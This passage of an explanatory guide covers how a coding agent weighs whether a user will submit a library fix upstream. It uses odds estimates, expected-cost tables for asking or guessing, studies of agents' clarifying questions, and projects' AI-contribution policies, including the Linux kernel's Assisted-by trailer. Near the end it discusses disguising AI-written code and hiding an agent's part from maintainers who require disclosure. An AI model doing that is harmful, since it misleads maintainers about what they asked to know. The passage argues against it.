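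The figures for contribution are higher when researchers ask developers why they fork. *Why and how developers fork what from whom in GitHub* (Jiang, Lo and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had each forked at least 30 repositories. In early 2014, 46% of 124 respondents mentioned pull requests in answer to an open question. In 2015, 79% of 162 respondents chose pull requests from a list, and 50% chose keeping a copy. Respondents could give several reasons and described their forking in general, so someone who submits changes from one fork in ten could truthfully have chosen pull requests. Only about 12% of the people contacted replied in the first round and 5% in the second.

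The 7% that Zhu and colleagues report from their 2025 data is a share of commits. It excludes forks that people made only to send a pull request, and including them would have raised the figure. The figure fits a user who has kept their own version of a library for years and asks for one more change.

None of these studies sampled people who give a coding agent a task, many of whom will have no public fork. Agents may also have raised or lowered the rates. De Icaza estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he now receives involve AI, and says that users who would once have reported a bug now send detailed patches. But he also says that AI has made it trivial to maintain a private fork, so his team keeps patches that would be troublesome to submit.

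### A worked estimate

With no measured rate for users of coding agents, the following calculation is illustrative. It assumes that 10% of users who ask an agent to change an open-source library mean to submit the result, which gives odds of 1 to 9. It also assumes a likelihood ratio of 3 for having one's own fork, and a ratio of 4 for a branch name that refers to an upstream issue. Multiplying the odds by both ratios gives:

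1/9 × 3 × 4 = 12/9

Odds of 12 to 9 that the user means to submit the change are a probability of 12/21, or 57%. Suppose the user adds, "make it work with our internal build", and that this remark is six times as common among people who will keep their change private. Multiplying the odds by 1/6 lowers them to 2 to 9, a probability of 18%.

The same sum is easier to check with a made-up population of 10,000 users.

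| What the agent knows | Users who will submit | Users who won't | Chance that this user will submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| The user also has a fork | 600 | 1,800 | 25% |
| The branch name also refers to an upstream issue | 240 | 180 | 57% |
| The user also mentions the internal build | 12 | 54 | 18% |

Each row includes only the users from the row above who also show the new signal. One assumption behind the table is that 60% of the people who will submit have a fork, compared with 20% of the others.

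The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the agent starts from the 14% that Fung and colleagues found, it must leave out the ratio for having a fork, because everyone in that count already had one. The issue-based branch name would then raise the estimate to 39%, and the remark about the internal build would cut it to 10%. If the agent started at 50%, which is closer to the later studies, the same steps would give 80% and then 40%. So the estimate from the repository alone could be above or below 50%, but the user's remark brings all three estimates below 50%.

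One of the forks that de Icaza came across shows how a repository can mislead an agent about whether the user means to submit changes. Its owner had apparently set an autonomous agent to fix all of SwiftTerm's open issues in quick succession. The fork and the large amount of work tied to upstream issues are the same two kinds of evidence that produce the 57%. But the owner never opened a pull request, and de Icaza supposes that they were just experimenting.

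### Signals that come from the same cause

An agent should multiply likelihood ratios only if each one measures what its signal adds to the signals already counted. For example, the branch name's ratio of 4 must mean that such names are four times as common among fork owners who will submit the change as among fork owners who won't. If the ratio were 4 among all users but only 2 among fork owners, the correct odds would be 6 to 9, and the estimate would fall from 57% to 40%.

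An agent can badly overestimate the chance that a user will submit a change if it counts the automatic `upstream` remote as evidence. If everyone in the table cloned their fork with GitHub's tool and kept its defaults, all 240 users who will submit have the remote, and so do all 180 who won't, so the agent should keep its estimate at 57%. If it instead gives the remote a ratio of 3 because contributors so often have one, the odds rise to 36 to 9 and the estimate rises to 80%.

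Evidence for a private plan can overlap in the same way. A user who works at a company may mention the internal build, commit under a company email address and work in a private mirror. If the agent gave each of these a ratio of 1/6, it would put the chance of submission at about 0.6%. But all three may only reflect where the user works, and companies do send patches upstream. De Icaza's team could have shown much the same evidence on the day he tried to submit its fix to Godot.

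No agent has measured ratios for these signals, so an agent shouldn't present a figure like 57% to the user as a finding. It can still check whether two pieces of evidence have the same cause, and count them once if they do. If the user pastes a link to issue 412, and the agent then names the branch after the issue and mentions it in the commit message, only the link counts as evidence, because the agent wrote the branch name and commit message itself.

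### Submitting now, submitting later, and maintaining the project

A user who wants to submit the date fix today and one who might submit it next month can have identical repositories, and their wording may differ only slightly. "Let's see if it works for us first" leaves open a later submission, while "it's only for us" mostly rules one out.

A branch left untouched for weeks may still be submitted upstream. Zhu and colleagues measured the time between the last commit in a fork and the pull request that followed. For 9% of about 158,000 pull requests, the wait was longer than average, and half of those waits lasted 32 days or more. Long waits were much more common for large submissions than for single commits, so a two-line date fix left untouched for a month is more likely to stay private than a big new feature left untouched for just as long.

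Users' plans to contribute can also change. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 18 developers and concluded in 2020 that independent versions of a project often develop gradually from ordinary forks, without a deliberate decision to split off. In their earlier study, the owner of a video-recording project recalled that the maintainer had rejected his pull request as incompatible with the project's vision, so he kept his own fork. An agent that finds an old pull request from the user should therefore check how it ended, because a refusal makes another attempt less certain.

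An agent can easily mistake a maintainer's work for private use. A maintainer can clone the original project directly, so there may be no fork and no remote called `upstream` to indicate a plan to contribute. The mistake is serious because the maintainer may push the finished commit straight to the public project without opening a pull request. Push rights suggest that the user is a maintainer, but a history of merging other people's patches is better evidence, because some former maintainers keep their access for years.

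Once the agent knows that the user is a maintainer, it can learn more from their recent commits than from the guide for outside contributors. If they always add a changelog entry to their bug fixes, they will probably want one for the date fix. But maintainers also write throwaway experiments, and some look after a private version for an employer, so the agent still needs to know where this change is going.

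## What to do when the user's plan is unclear

In the worked estimate, the chance that the user would submit the date fix was 57% based on the repository alone, and it fell to 18% after the remark about an internal build. Neither figure is enough to decide whether to write the changelog entry that the library's maintainers ask for. The agent can write the entry anyway, leave it out without comment, ask the user about their plan, or leave it out and say in its final report that a submission would still need one.

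Each option inconveniences the user when it is the wrong choice. If the agent writes a changelog entry for a fix that stays private, the user has to work out what the entry is for, and the extra line may conflict with upstream's changelog at the next update. If the agent silently leaves out an entry that the maintainers want, the user loses time to another round of review. Asking interrupts a user who may have handed over the task so they could do something else. A note in the final report takes only seconds to read, but a user who does submit the fix then has to come back for the entry.

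### Comparing the costs

The agent can compare the options by multiplying the cost of each mistake by the chance of making it. If p is the probability that the user will submit the change, the expected costs are:

- Following the rule: (1 − p) × the cost of following it needlessly
- Leaving it out: p × the cost of omitting it when the maintainers want it
- Asking: the cost of the question

These calculations leave out the work of following a rule the user needs, because somebody has to do that work eventually. They also assume the user knows the answer. No one has measured how long this work takes for contribution rules, so the minutes below are assumptions.

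Suppose an unneeded commit-message prefix puzzles the user for 1 minute, and a missing one adds 10 minutes of review. Following the project's format then takes less time on average than ignoring it whenever p, the probability that the user plans to contribute upstream, is above 1/11, or about 9%. The agent should therefore use the format at both 57% and 18%. If answering a question takes the user 2 minutes, the agent should never ask about the format, because following it needlessly wastes only 1 minute.

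A changelog entry takes more effort to write, check and remove. Suppose a needless entry wastes 5 minutes, a missing one wastes 10 and asking the user takes 2. If there is a 57% chance that the entry is needed, writing it would waste 2.1 minutes on average and leaving it out would waste 5.7, so the agent should ask. If the chance is 18%, the averages are 4.1 and 1.8 minutes, so the agent should leave the entry out.

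The estimate of 10 minutes for a missing entry applies when the user first hears about it from a maintainer. If the agent mentions the missing entry in its final report, the user can ask for it before submitting. Suppose that this second request takes 4 minutes, and that reading the note takes a quarter of a minute whether or not the user submits anything. Leaving the entry out and mentioning it then takes the user 4p + 0.25 minutes on average.

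| Chance that the user will submit | Write the entry | Leave it out | Ask | Leave it out and mention it | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.3 | Leave it out |
| 18% | 4.1 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.0 | Leave it out and mention it |
| 40% | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2 | 1.9 | Leave it out and mention it |
| 57% | 2.1 | 5.7 | 2 | 2.5 | Ask |
| 80% | 1.0 | 8.0 | 2 | 3.5 | Write the entry |

With these figures, asking is the cheapest option only between about 44% and 60%. Without the note, that range would start at 20%.

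At 57%, asking saves only about nine seconds on average compared with writing the entry. Some users will also answer that they haven't decided, so the agent still won't know the plan. If one user in ten says so, the expected time for asking rises to 2.2 minutes and writing the entry becomes slightly faster. An agent doesn't need to worry about such close calls, since the wrong choice wastes only seconds.

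In decision theory, the benefit of a question is called the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had agents estimate how much better their final decision would be, on average, if they knew the answer. The agents asked only if the improvement outweighed the interruption. If the only choice is whether to write the changelog entry, a clear answer saves the smaller of the two expected losses of time. That is 2.1 minutes at 57% and 1.8 minutes at 18%, so a 2-minute question is worth asking only in the first case.

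Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested an adapted version in customer service. Their agents burdened users slightly more and did slightly worse on the tasks than agents that could ask freely. This may be because the adapted version estimated how much an answer would reveal about the user's needs rather than how much it would improve the result. Neither group tested the method on coding.

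### Which rules can wait

The closing note is useful because an agent can easily add a changelog entry to a finished fix. Other rules are harder to retrofit, meaning to satisfy after the work is done. From easiest to hardest, the main ones are:

| Rule | What the agent has to do after finishing the fix |
|---|---|
| Commit-message format | Reword the message, which takes seconds if nobody else has built on the commit |
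| Changelog entry | Add a line or a small file |
| Licence header | Add a few lines to each new file |
| A separate commit for each change | Sort the edits into groups and check that the code works after each commit |
| No AI-written code | Nothing the agent does can help, because someone would have to write a new fix without AI |

For the first three rules, the agent loses little by waiting until the user decides. With python-dateutil, it has to wait anyway, because contributors name the changelog file after the pull request.

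The agent should commit each repair separately even if a submission seems unlikely. Suppose the user also asks the agent to fix a crash on empty dates. Committing each repair when it is ready takes almost no extra effort, while separating them later can be fiddly if both changed the same lines. Separate commits also help with a private copy, because upstream may later fix one of the bugs, and the user can then drop that patch and keep the other.

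A ban on AI-written code is different because it concerns how the code was written. If the user may want to submit to a project with such a ban, the agent needs to mention the ban before it writes anything, because a note at the end would come too late.

Some experimental evidence supports leaving the easier rules until later. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld a piece of information from agents and supplied it between 10% and 90% of the way through the task. In some tasks, the agents had to repair code without knowing a rule or limit that the result had to respect. At least one of three attempts succeeded in 81% of these cases when the agents learned the rule or limit at the 10% point, 68% when they learned it at the 90% point, and 56% when they never learned it.

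Late information helped much less when agents didn't know what they were supposed to produce. In short tasks using software tools, information about the goal raised the success rate from 40% to 78% if it arrived 10% of the way through, but made no difference by 70%. Gulati and colleagues attribute such differences to how much of the agent's earlier work depended on the missing information. They also claim in their summary that clarification after the midpoint is worse for agents than none, but their code-repair results contradict this.

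The user's plan to submit the date fix is a goal, but little of the work depends on it, because the agent has to find the fault, repair it and test the repair either way. The code-repair results come from only 18 task variants, none of which involved a contribution rule. Still, most contribution rules should be easier to satisfy late than rules about how the code behaves, because the agent can meet them without changing the code.

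### Why attestations stay out of the comparison

A sign-off takes about a second to type, and a project that requires one won't merge a patch without it. If the agent assumed that a needless sign-off wastes 1 second and a missing one wastes 10 minutes, then under the formula it would add the line whenever the chance of submission was above about 0.2%.

An agent would be wrong to add a sign-off on its own initiative, however likely a submission was. The formula counts only minutes, but a sign-off would claim, in the user's name, that they had certified something when they hadn't. That claim would be false even if the maintainers merged the patch and nobody ever checked. A needless changelog entry, by contrast, is clutter that the user can delete.

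A sign-off or CLA signature counts only if the person it names gives it, so the agent has to leave it to the user, even when the user has said they will definitely submit the fix. The chance of submission affects only whether the agent should mention the requirement. If that chance is 57%, the agent should tell the user that the project requires a sign-off, but it doesn't need to tell someone who has ruled out submitting the fix.

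### OpenAI's guidance on unclear intent

OpenAI gives its models similar advice without the arithmetic. When a user's intent is unclear, a model should give a robust answer or make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. A model acting as an agent should be cautious and minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

For the date fix, the agent can safely guess about the changelog because either guess is easy to correct. Guessing that the user wants a pull request opened isn't safe, because a pull request is public and notifies the maintainers, and closing it an hour later doesn't fully undo that. In OpenAI's example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the model should offer to archive them instead so that the user can recover any they turn out to need.

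OpenAI also prefers actions that the model can reverse itself to ones that the user would have to reverse. An agent that decides to write a changelog entry the user may not want can follow this advice by putting the entry in a separate commit, which it can later remove without touching the fix.

OpenAI wants the user and the model to share an understanding of how far the model may act alone, which it calls the scope of autonomy. This covers the goals the model may pursue, the side effects the user accepts, and when the model must stop for approval. A coding product's design can set much of this. For example, if the user has turned on automatic code changes, the agent may edit files without asking each time. The agent must stay within the agreed scope even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest, but it can ask the user to widen it.

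An assistant can also ask too many questions. OpenAI warns that asking for confirmation of trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". A user who has just approved a message prefix, a changelog line and a licence header may approve a push to a public server without reading the question. A needless question can therefore make the user's later answers less reliable, in addition to taking the assumed 2 minutes.

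### Whether agents ask when they should

Several recent experiments have tested whether coding agents ask for missing information. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model shorten 500 real GitHub issues, leaving out important details. Another model played the user and could supply those details from the full text. When the agents were required to ask questions, they fixed up to 74% more issues than they did from the shortened text alone.

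The agents rarely asked questions without encouragement. In a second test, six models received either a full or a shortened issue and were told they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked needlessly in 8% of cases with the full issue and failed to ask in 44% of cases with the shortened one. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, those figures fell to 3% and 18%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three prompts. With a moderately encouraging prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked in 95% of the cases where it had the full issue.

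All six models date from 2024 or 2025, but newer ones also had trouble when nobody told them they needed to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 150 software tasks, each with three to five gaps that mostly became apparent only during the work. When the models had all the information in advance, they solved 67% to 85% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves whether to use a tool for asking a human, they solved 1% to 9%. The best model asked about only 36% of the gaps.

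*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that were explicitly told to clarify. The 100 tasks came from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agents could question a simulated client without limit, but only before they started writing the software. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks without asking anything, 49% after asking, and 75% when given the complete requirements. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67% after asking.

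These experiments show that agents often miss important gaps, and that answers help a great deal when the software can't work without them. They don't show whether agents ask sensibly about contribution rules. The researchers scored the agents mainly by whether the software passed its tests, and a date parser can pass its tests without a changelog entry. Trinh and colleagues also included only gaps that were essential to the task and too open-ended to guess. That would probably have excluded a question about whether the user will submit the fix, because an agent guessing at random would be right half the time.

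The simulated users were also easier to get answers from than many real users, because they had the missing information and were always available. A real user may be in a meeting, or may not decide whether to submit the fix until they have seen it work.

Zhang and colleagues studied the opposite problem, agents that ask too many questions. They tested eight models in customer service, also with simulated users, and limited the number of optional questions per conversation. They measured the burden on users by counting the questions and adding a penalty for any that were hard to read or not worth asking. Compared with unlimited questions, a limit of one reduced the burden by 73% but kept only 49% of the benefit from asking. A limit of three reduced it by 36% and kept 80% of the benefit. Telling the agents to ask sparingly instead reduced the burden by only 16%, so a company that wants its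 coding agent to interrupt less may need to set a firm limit.

### One question about the plan

An agent that can ask only a few questions should ask about the user's plan rather than about each rule. Zhang and colleagues rate a question as valuable only if the conversation doesn't already contain the answer, tools can't find it, the task needs it and the user can supply it. "Are you going to submit this?" meets all four conditions when the evidence about the user's plan is mixed. "Does this project need a changelog entry?" fails the second condition because the agent can find the answer in the contributing guide, and the user may not know it.

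The user's plan also determines whether several of the project's rules apply. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a good agent as one that finds the few facts that change its decision. It measures the value of a missing fact by how much that fact could change the best choice. A fact that affects three choices can be worth asking about even if no single choice would justify the question.

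At 18%, a missing changelog entry alone doesn't justify a 2-minute question. Suppose the guide also asks for a paragraph in the manual and an example in the documentation, and we assume the same times for each as for the changelog entry. Doing all three would then waste an expected 12.3 minutes, and silently leaving them out would lose 5.5. Mentioning them in a note and repairing them one at a time would take an expected 2.4 minutes, so a 2-minute question is now the best option. But if the user could get all three with one 4-minute request, the note would again take about 1 minute, and the agent shouldn't ask.

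The agent should look at the code and the guide before asking the user anything. If the guide requires only a message format, the agent has nothing to ask about. In the study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked only about what they couldn't find there. When the researchers required both models to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 learned about as much from an average of four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from an average of six.

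For the date fix, a suitable question would be:

> Are you planning to send this fix to the library's maintainers, or is it just for your own copy? They want a changelog entry with every fix, so I'll write one if you're submitting it. If you haven't decided, I'll leave it out for now, and we can add it later.

The agent explains in its question why the answer matters, so even a user who has never heard of a changelog can answer. The agent can usually keep working on the fix while it waits, because the fix is the same whether or not the user plans to contribute it upstream. If the user hasn't decided, the agent should leave the changelog entry for later, as it offered, and not ask again unless something changes.

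### When nobody can answer

Users sometimes start an agent in the evening and read the result the next day, or have a script start one whenever a test fails. If the agent stops overnight to ask a question, the user may find an unfinished fix in the morning. So an agent that knows the user is about to leave should ask its questions before it starts. Li and colleagues found some evidence that people can supply much of the missing information early. In the first quarter of the real conversations behind their tasks, clients revealed an average of 69% of the requirements missing from their first request.

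If the agent has nobody to ask even at the start, it has to choose whether to follow the rule. OpenAI tells its models that, when uncertainty persists, they should make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable in any plausible scenario and avoid significant risks that the user hasn't approved. Under the assumptions for a changelog entry, writing it should cause less trouble than leaving it out with a note if the chance of submission is above about 53%. At 57%, the agent should write the entry, although it would have asked if the user had been there. At 18%, it should still leave the entry out and mention the omission.

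Putting the entry in a separate commit makes it easier to remove. If this cut the time lost to a needless entry from 5 minutes to 2, writing the entry would be the better choice when the chance that it's needed is above about 29%. The agent should still say in its report that it added the entry, so the user knows which commit to drop.

The agent shouldn't treat the user's absence as permission to open a pull request, post to a mailing list or sign anything, however likely a submission seems. It can finish the work on a local branch and leave those steps until the user is back in the morning.

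If the user mentioned the internal build before leaving, the agent could end its report like this:

> The parser now reads "7 Oct 26" as a date in 2026, and all the tests pass. I assumed you only need this for your internal build, so I didn't write a changelog entry. If you send the fix upstream, the maintainers will want an entry, which I can add, and a sign-off, which has to come from you.

The agent should put the note where the user will read it before submitting the fix. If a script started the agent, that may be the summary the script sends to the team, since few people will open the full log of a successful run. The agent shouldn't put the note in the commit message, because submitting the fix could then send the maintainers a comment meant only for the user.

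## Checking the project's rules on AI help before writing code

Some projects refuse all AI-written code, and an agent can't undo having written a fix. So if the user may want to submit the date fix, the agent should look for the project's rules on AI help before it edits anything.

A user who keeps the fix private can ignore the project's ban on AI help. The library's licence lets them change their own copy with any tool they like, and the maintainers decide only what they accept upstream.

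The agent should still mention a ban unless the user has ruled out a submission. Suppose a one-line warning takes 15 seconds to read, while a user who learns of the ban too late wastes 30 minutes checking the agent's code, preparing a pull request and reading the refusal. The warning then saves time on average if the chance of submission is above about 0.8%. The remark about an internal build lowered that chance to 18%, so the warning is still worth giving.

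### Where projects keep these rules

Open Source Says No, a catalogue of bans on AI-written contributions, links to each project's policy. Immich, a photo manager, has its ban in the contributing guide. Zig, a programming language, has its ban in the README, and gh-dash, a terminal program for GitHub, has a separate file called AI_POLICY.md. Servo, a web engine, has its policy in an online book, which an agent could miss if it searched only the cloned repository.

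The agent should read the full text of the contributing guide, the README, AGENTS.md, any separate AI policy and the pull request template, and follow their links to other policy pages. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires an agent looking for bugs to read all the listed process documents before it starts, and not to rely on passages found by keyword search. A search for "AI" would miss the sentence that bans AI content in Servo, because it refers to "large language models or other probabilistic tools".

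A large project's main policy may leave decisions about AI help to individual maintainers. According to the Linux kernel documentation, maintainers can treat an AI-assisted patch like any other, ask for extra testing or reject it outright. So the agent should also look for rules specific to the part of the project it is about to change.

Past commits are a poor substitute for the written policy. The ban at Meilisearch, a search engine, covers only "external contributions", so an AI-written commit by one of its own developers doesn't mean an outsider can submit one.

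If the agent finds no rule, it can write the fix, but if the user plans to submit it, the agent should say that it found no rule. The maintainers may still object, and the user can ask them before anyone does the work.

### How much help a ban leaves room for

Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) claims that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI-written contributions, but gives no count. Open Source Says No listed 22 bans in November 2026. The list takes suggestions from readers and doesn't try to sample projects, so it can't show how common bans are, but it is useful for showing how much they differ.

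Servo's developers don't accept contributions that include AI-generated content. That rule covers what goes into the patch, so an agent could probably still find and explain the bug, as long as the user writes the fix.

Godot's developers adopted new rules in 2026 after a flood of poor pull requests wore down their reviewers. According to Hackaday's *Godot’s New Contributing Policy Adds Barriers For AI Slop*, the rules ban autonomous agents, substantial AI-written code and "vibe coding" (having an AI write software without paying much attention to the code). They also ban AI-written text in messages between people, so the user would have to personally write the pull request's description and any replies to reviewers.

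The Linux kernel's maintainers accept AI-written code only if the person who submits it reviews all of it, makes sure it complies with the kernel's licence, and takes full responsibility for it. Only a person may sign off on the patch or send it.

AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026) is a policy that any project can copy. Under it, maintainers don't ask what contributors do on their own machines, but anyone who opens a pull request affirms that they wrote it themselves and must have reproduced the problem. Contributors may not add notes about AI tools, and maintainers may automatically close a submission that has one.

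The stb project, a set of small C and C++ libraries, refuses even code and bug reports that an AI has only reviewed or analysed. If an agent checked a patch that the user had written by hand, the project would no longer accept it.

The table applies these policies to three kinds of help. "Probably" marks cases where the wording leaves room for doubt.

| Policy | Finding the fault and explaining the code | Writing the fix | Reviewing the user's own patch |
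|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Yes, but the user should mention a tool that found the bug | Yes, on the conditions above | Yes |
| Godot | Probably | Small parts at most | Probably |
| Servo | Probably | No | Probably, if the user writes any corrections |
| *Human Responsible* | Yes, but the user must also reproduce the bug | No | Yes, if the user writes any corrections |
| stb | No | No | No |

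If the date library had Servo's rule, the agent could tell the user before its first edit:

> The maintainers don't accept AI-written code. If you plan to send them the fix, I can find the bug and explain it, and you can write the change yourself. If it's only for your own copy, I'll write it now.

If the user chooses to write the fix, the agent should explain what to change rather than supply code to copy, because a patch typed from the agent's code would still contain AI-generated content. For example, the agent could say that the parser adds 1900 to every two-digit year and should instead choose the century from today's date.

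If the user is away overnight and might submit the fix, the agent can finish the diagnosis and put its repair on a separate branch. Its report should mention the ban before describing the repair, so the user can decide whether to look at the code.

### Why no single AI trailer suits every project

A trailer is a structured line at the end of a commit message, such as a sign-off. Some agents add one to say that an AI helped, but projects' rules on this differ. In 2026 the Software Freedom Conservancy, an open-source charity, published 14 recommendations for contributors who use AI. According to Help Net Security's *Best practices for AI in open-source work*, the Conservancy considers disclosure a moral imperative and wants each commit to record the AI system's name, its version and what it did, in a form that software can read. Such a trailer could get a pull request closed automatically under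 *Human Responsible*. An agent that never added trailers would avoid that problem but break the rules of projects that require them.

Even a trailer written for one particular project can become outdated. In 2025, kernel developers agreed on guidance for AI assistants at their annual Maintainers Summit, and they released it with Linux 7.0 in 2026. The Linux kernel documentation for that version asks for a trailer in this form:

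`Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]`

By July 2026, developers were arguing about the purpose of the trailer. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, remembered two reasons for naming the model. If a court ruling on copyright went against a model, or the model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw, developers could find the commits it had helped to write. But Corbet (2026), in *Re: [PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, couldn't say whether this would ever be useful. Only about 5% of the commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2 had the trailer, and he thought the project should either enforce the rule or drop it.

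Christian Brauner, another developer, objected that the kernel's history was becoming free advertising for AI companies. Brauner (2026), in *Re: [PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, wanted to drop the general rule and let each part of the kernel set its own. Jeff Layton of Red Hat posted a patch to remove the requirement. In reply, Pinchart (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] Documentation*, pointed out that a separate guidelines page still included a request that contributors disclose AI-generated content.

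Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, opposed the removal at first. In a message quoted by Stoakes (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] Documentation*, he said contributors could make up a name for the model. He only wanted to know whether they had used a large language model (LLM), so he could review the patch with that in mind.

On 22 July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a compromise that Brauner had written:

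`Assisted-by: LLM [TOOL1] [TOOL2]`

Corbet hesitated to apply the change without a consensus, because he didn't think setting such a policy was his role. He also asked whether the shorter form would be enough to stop at least one maintainer from deleting the trailers from patches. By 7 September, the Linux kernel documentation had the shorter form.

It lasted only a few weeks. On 8 October, attendees at the Maintainers Summit in Prague agreed to drop the trailer, and Sasha Levin of Nvidia posted a patch to remove it the next day. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites a count by the news site LWN, in which 1,884 of 18,533 changes for Linux 7.3, or about 10%, had the trailer. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now used LLMs. If 90% of patches also involved an LLM, about 89% of those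 without the trailer would have involved one, so a reviewer could infer almost nothing from its absence.

Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reported in mid-October that Kroah-Hartman now supported the removal, but that nobody had merged it yet. A copy of the page from 5 November no longer has a section on attribution. The instructions for committing a bug fix have also lost the request to add the Assisted-by trailer, which came at the end of that step in September, while the rest of the step remains. The maintainers almost certainly removed the requirement on purpose, since a copying error is unlikely to have caused both changes.

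They did not move it to another page, but they still want to know how contributors made their patches. Attendees at the summit suggested putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. The separate guidelines, which Levin's patch was to leave unchanged, call for contributors to say which tools they used, which parts of the patch those tools affected and how they tested the result. The guidelines apply even if the AI wrote only the commit message, but not if it just corrected spelling or reformatted code.

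LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that it will be hard to tell whether an LLM introduced a serious defect. Dropping the trailer does lose the record that Corbet described in July. But only about a tenth of the changes had trailers, so a search for one model's mistakes would probably have missed most of them anyway.

### Reading the current rules

An agent would find an instruction to name its model in a copy of Linux 7.0, `Assisted-by: LLM` in a copy from September, and no trailer in a copy from November. An agent that relied on its training could follow any of these versions, or none if its training ended before the first.

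The agent should therefore read the upstream version of the rules, even if the user's copy has the same file. With Git, it can do this without changing the user's files. If the original project's remote is called `upstream` and its main branch `main`, these commands download the latest version and display its contributing guide:

`git fetch upstream`
`git show upstream/main:CONTRIBUTING.md`

If the policy is on a website, the agent needs to open the current page. It should check again if weeks pass before the user submits the fix.

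The kernel's rules have continued to change. In November 2026, Torvalds merged revised instructions for security bugs, which Help Net Security describes in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026). If someone found a bug with AI help, the fix goes through the public process, but the report and the code that reproduces the bug go privately to the maintainers. The reasoning is that several researchers often find such bugs on the same day, so secrecy would protect nobody. A user can follow this rule only if they know that the agent found the bug. According to Antipov's *Linux готовится принять искусственный интеллект в команду разработчиков* (2026), Linux 7.5 may include special instructions for agents that look for bugs and prepare fixes.

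### If the user decides to submit after the agent has written the code

A user may ask for a private fix, see that it works and only then decide to send it upstream. Neither the user nor the agent has done anything wrong, but it now matters to the maintainers that an agent helped write the code.

The user can submit the code to the kernel with an explanation of how it was produced. They still need to explain this if they rewrite parts of the code, because the kernel's guidelines cover a file that an assistant generated and a person then cleaned up.

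If a project bans AI-generated code, the user may have no way to make the agent's patch acceptable. The developers of QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, decline contributions that they believe "include or derive from AI generated content". A user who reads the agent's repair and rewrites it in their own style has arguably still derived their version from it. The agent shouldn't offer to rename variables or rearrange lines so the code looks handwritten, because that would only disguise where it came from.

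There may be only one sensible way to write a two-line date fix, so a user starting from scratch could end up with the same lines the agent wrote. The user can tell the maintainers what happened and ask whether they would accept a new version, or report the bug and let somebody who hasn't seen the agent's code fix it. Some bans on AI help also cover bug reports, so the agent should check before helping to write one. If neither option works, the user can keep the fix private.

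A record of who wrote what is useful. The Conservancy recommends that contributors keep their prompts and their exchanges with the AI, and the kernel project asks in its guidelines for the prompts or, after a long session, a summary. A user who decides to submit a month later may not remember which lines the agent wrote, so the agent should identify them in its log or final report. It doesn't need to do this in the commit message, where it might break a rule against AI notes.

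### If the user asks the agent to hide its part

Suppose the date library's maintainers require contributors to disclose AI help, and the user says, "Leave out the AI part, or they'll just close it." The worry may be justified. Linux Stans reports that some kernel contributors knew about the Assisted-by rule but didn't disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash. A contributor who discloses AI help may get a slower or stricter review than one who hides it.

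The user gets to decide whether to submit the fix, and may have good reasons to withhold some details. Theodore Ts'o, a kernel developer quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] Documentation*, mentions contributors who use unreleased products whose names aren't public. If the maintainers only want to know whether an AI helped, the user can say that one did without naming it. Where nobody requires disclosure, the agent can leave out any mention of itself if the user prefers.

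But the maintainers also have to decide how much time to spend on the patch and what to look for. If they require disclosure for that purpose, a contributor who hides the agent's part misleads them about something they asked to know. The user can't agree to this on the maintainers' behalf. The agent should refuse to write a false statement or prepare a submission that hides its part, although it can still finish the fix for the user's own copy.

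When the kernel's maintainers were dropping the trailer, Laurent Pinchart argued that a policy makes the project's expectations clear even if some people cheat. Torvalds replied that he expects people to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use, and compared rules against AI to telling developers not to use compilers. Torvalds is right that disclosure can't show whether a contributor understands the code, but it can still prompt a reviewer to ask, because someone can submit AI-written code without having read it. Even if a disclosure rule is pointless, the maintainers can drop it openly, as the kernel's did with the trailer, and a contributor who secretly ignores it takes that choice away from them.

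The agent could answer the user like this:

> The maintainers require contributors to disclose AI help, so I can't prepare a pull request that hides it. I can write a short note saying that I drafted the fix, and add that you reviewed and tested it once you've done so. If you'd rather not submit the fix, it will still work in your own copy.

The AI assistant shouldn't contact the maintainers without the user's knowledge. The user may still submit the fix without the note disclosing AI help, and is then responsible for what they tell the maintainers. Maintainers can also make it less risky for contributors to be honest about using AI. The Conservancy recommends that even projects that ban AI help entirely respond to AI-assisted work as courteously as they would to any inadequate first patch.

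Under *Human Responsible*, the maintainers ask contributors not to add a note about AI, so leaving one out hides nothing the maintainers want to know. But opening the pull request affirms that the user wrote the fix themselves, which would be false if the agent wrote it. The agent can't correct that with a note, so the user would have to write the fix.

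## Preparing commit messages, changelog entries and licence headers

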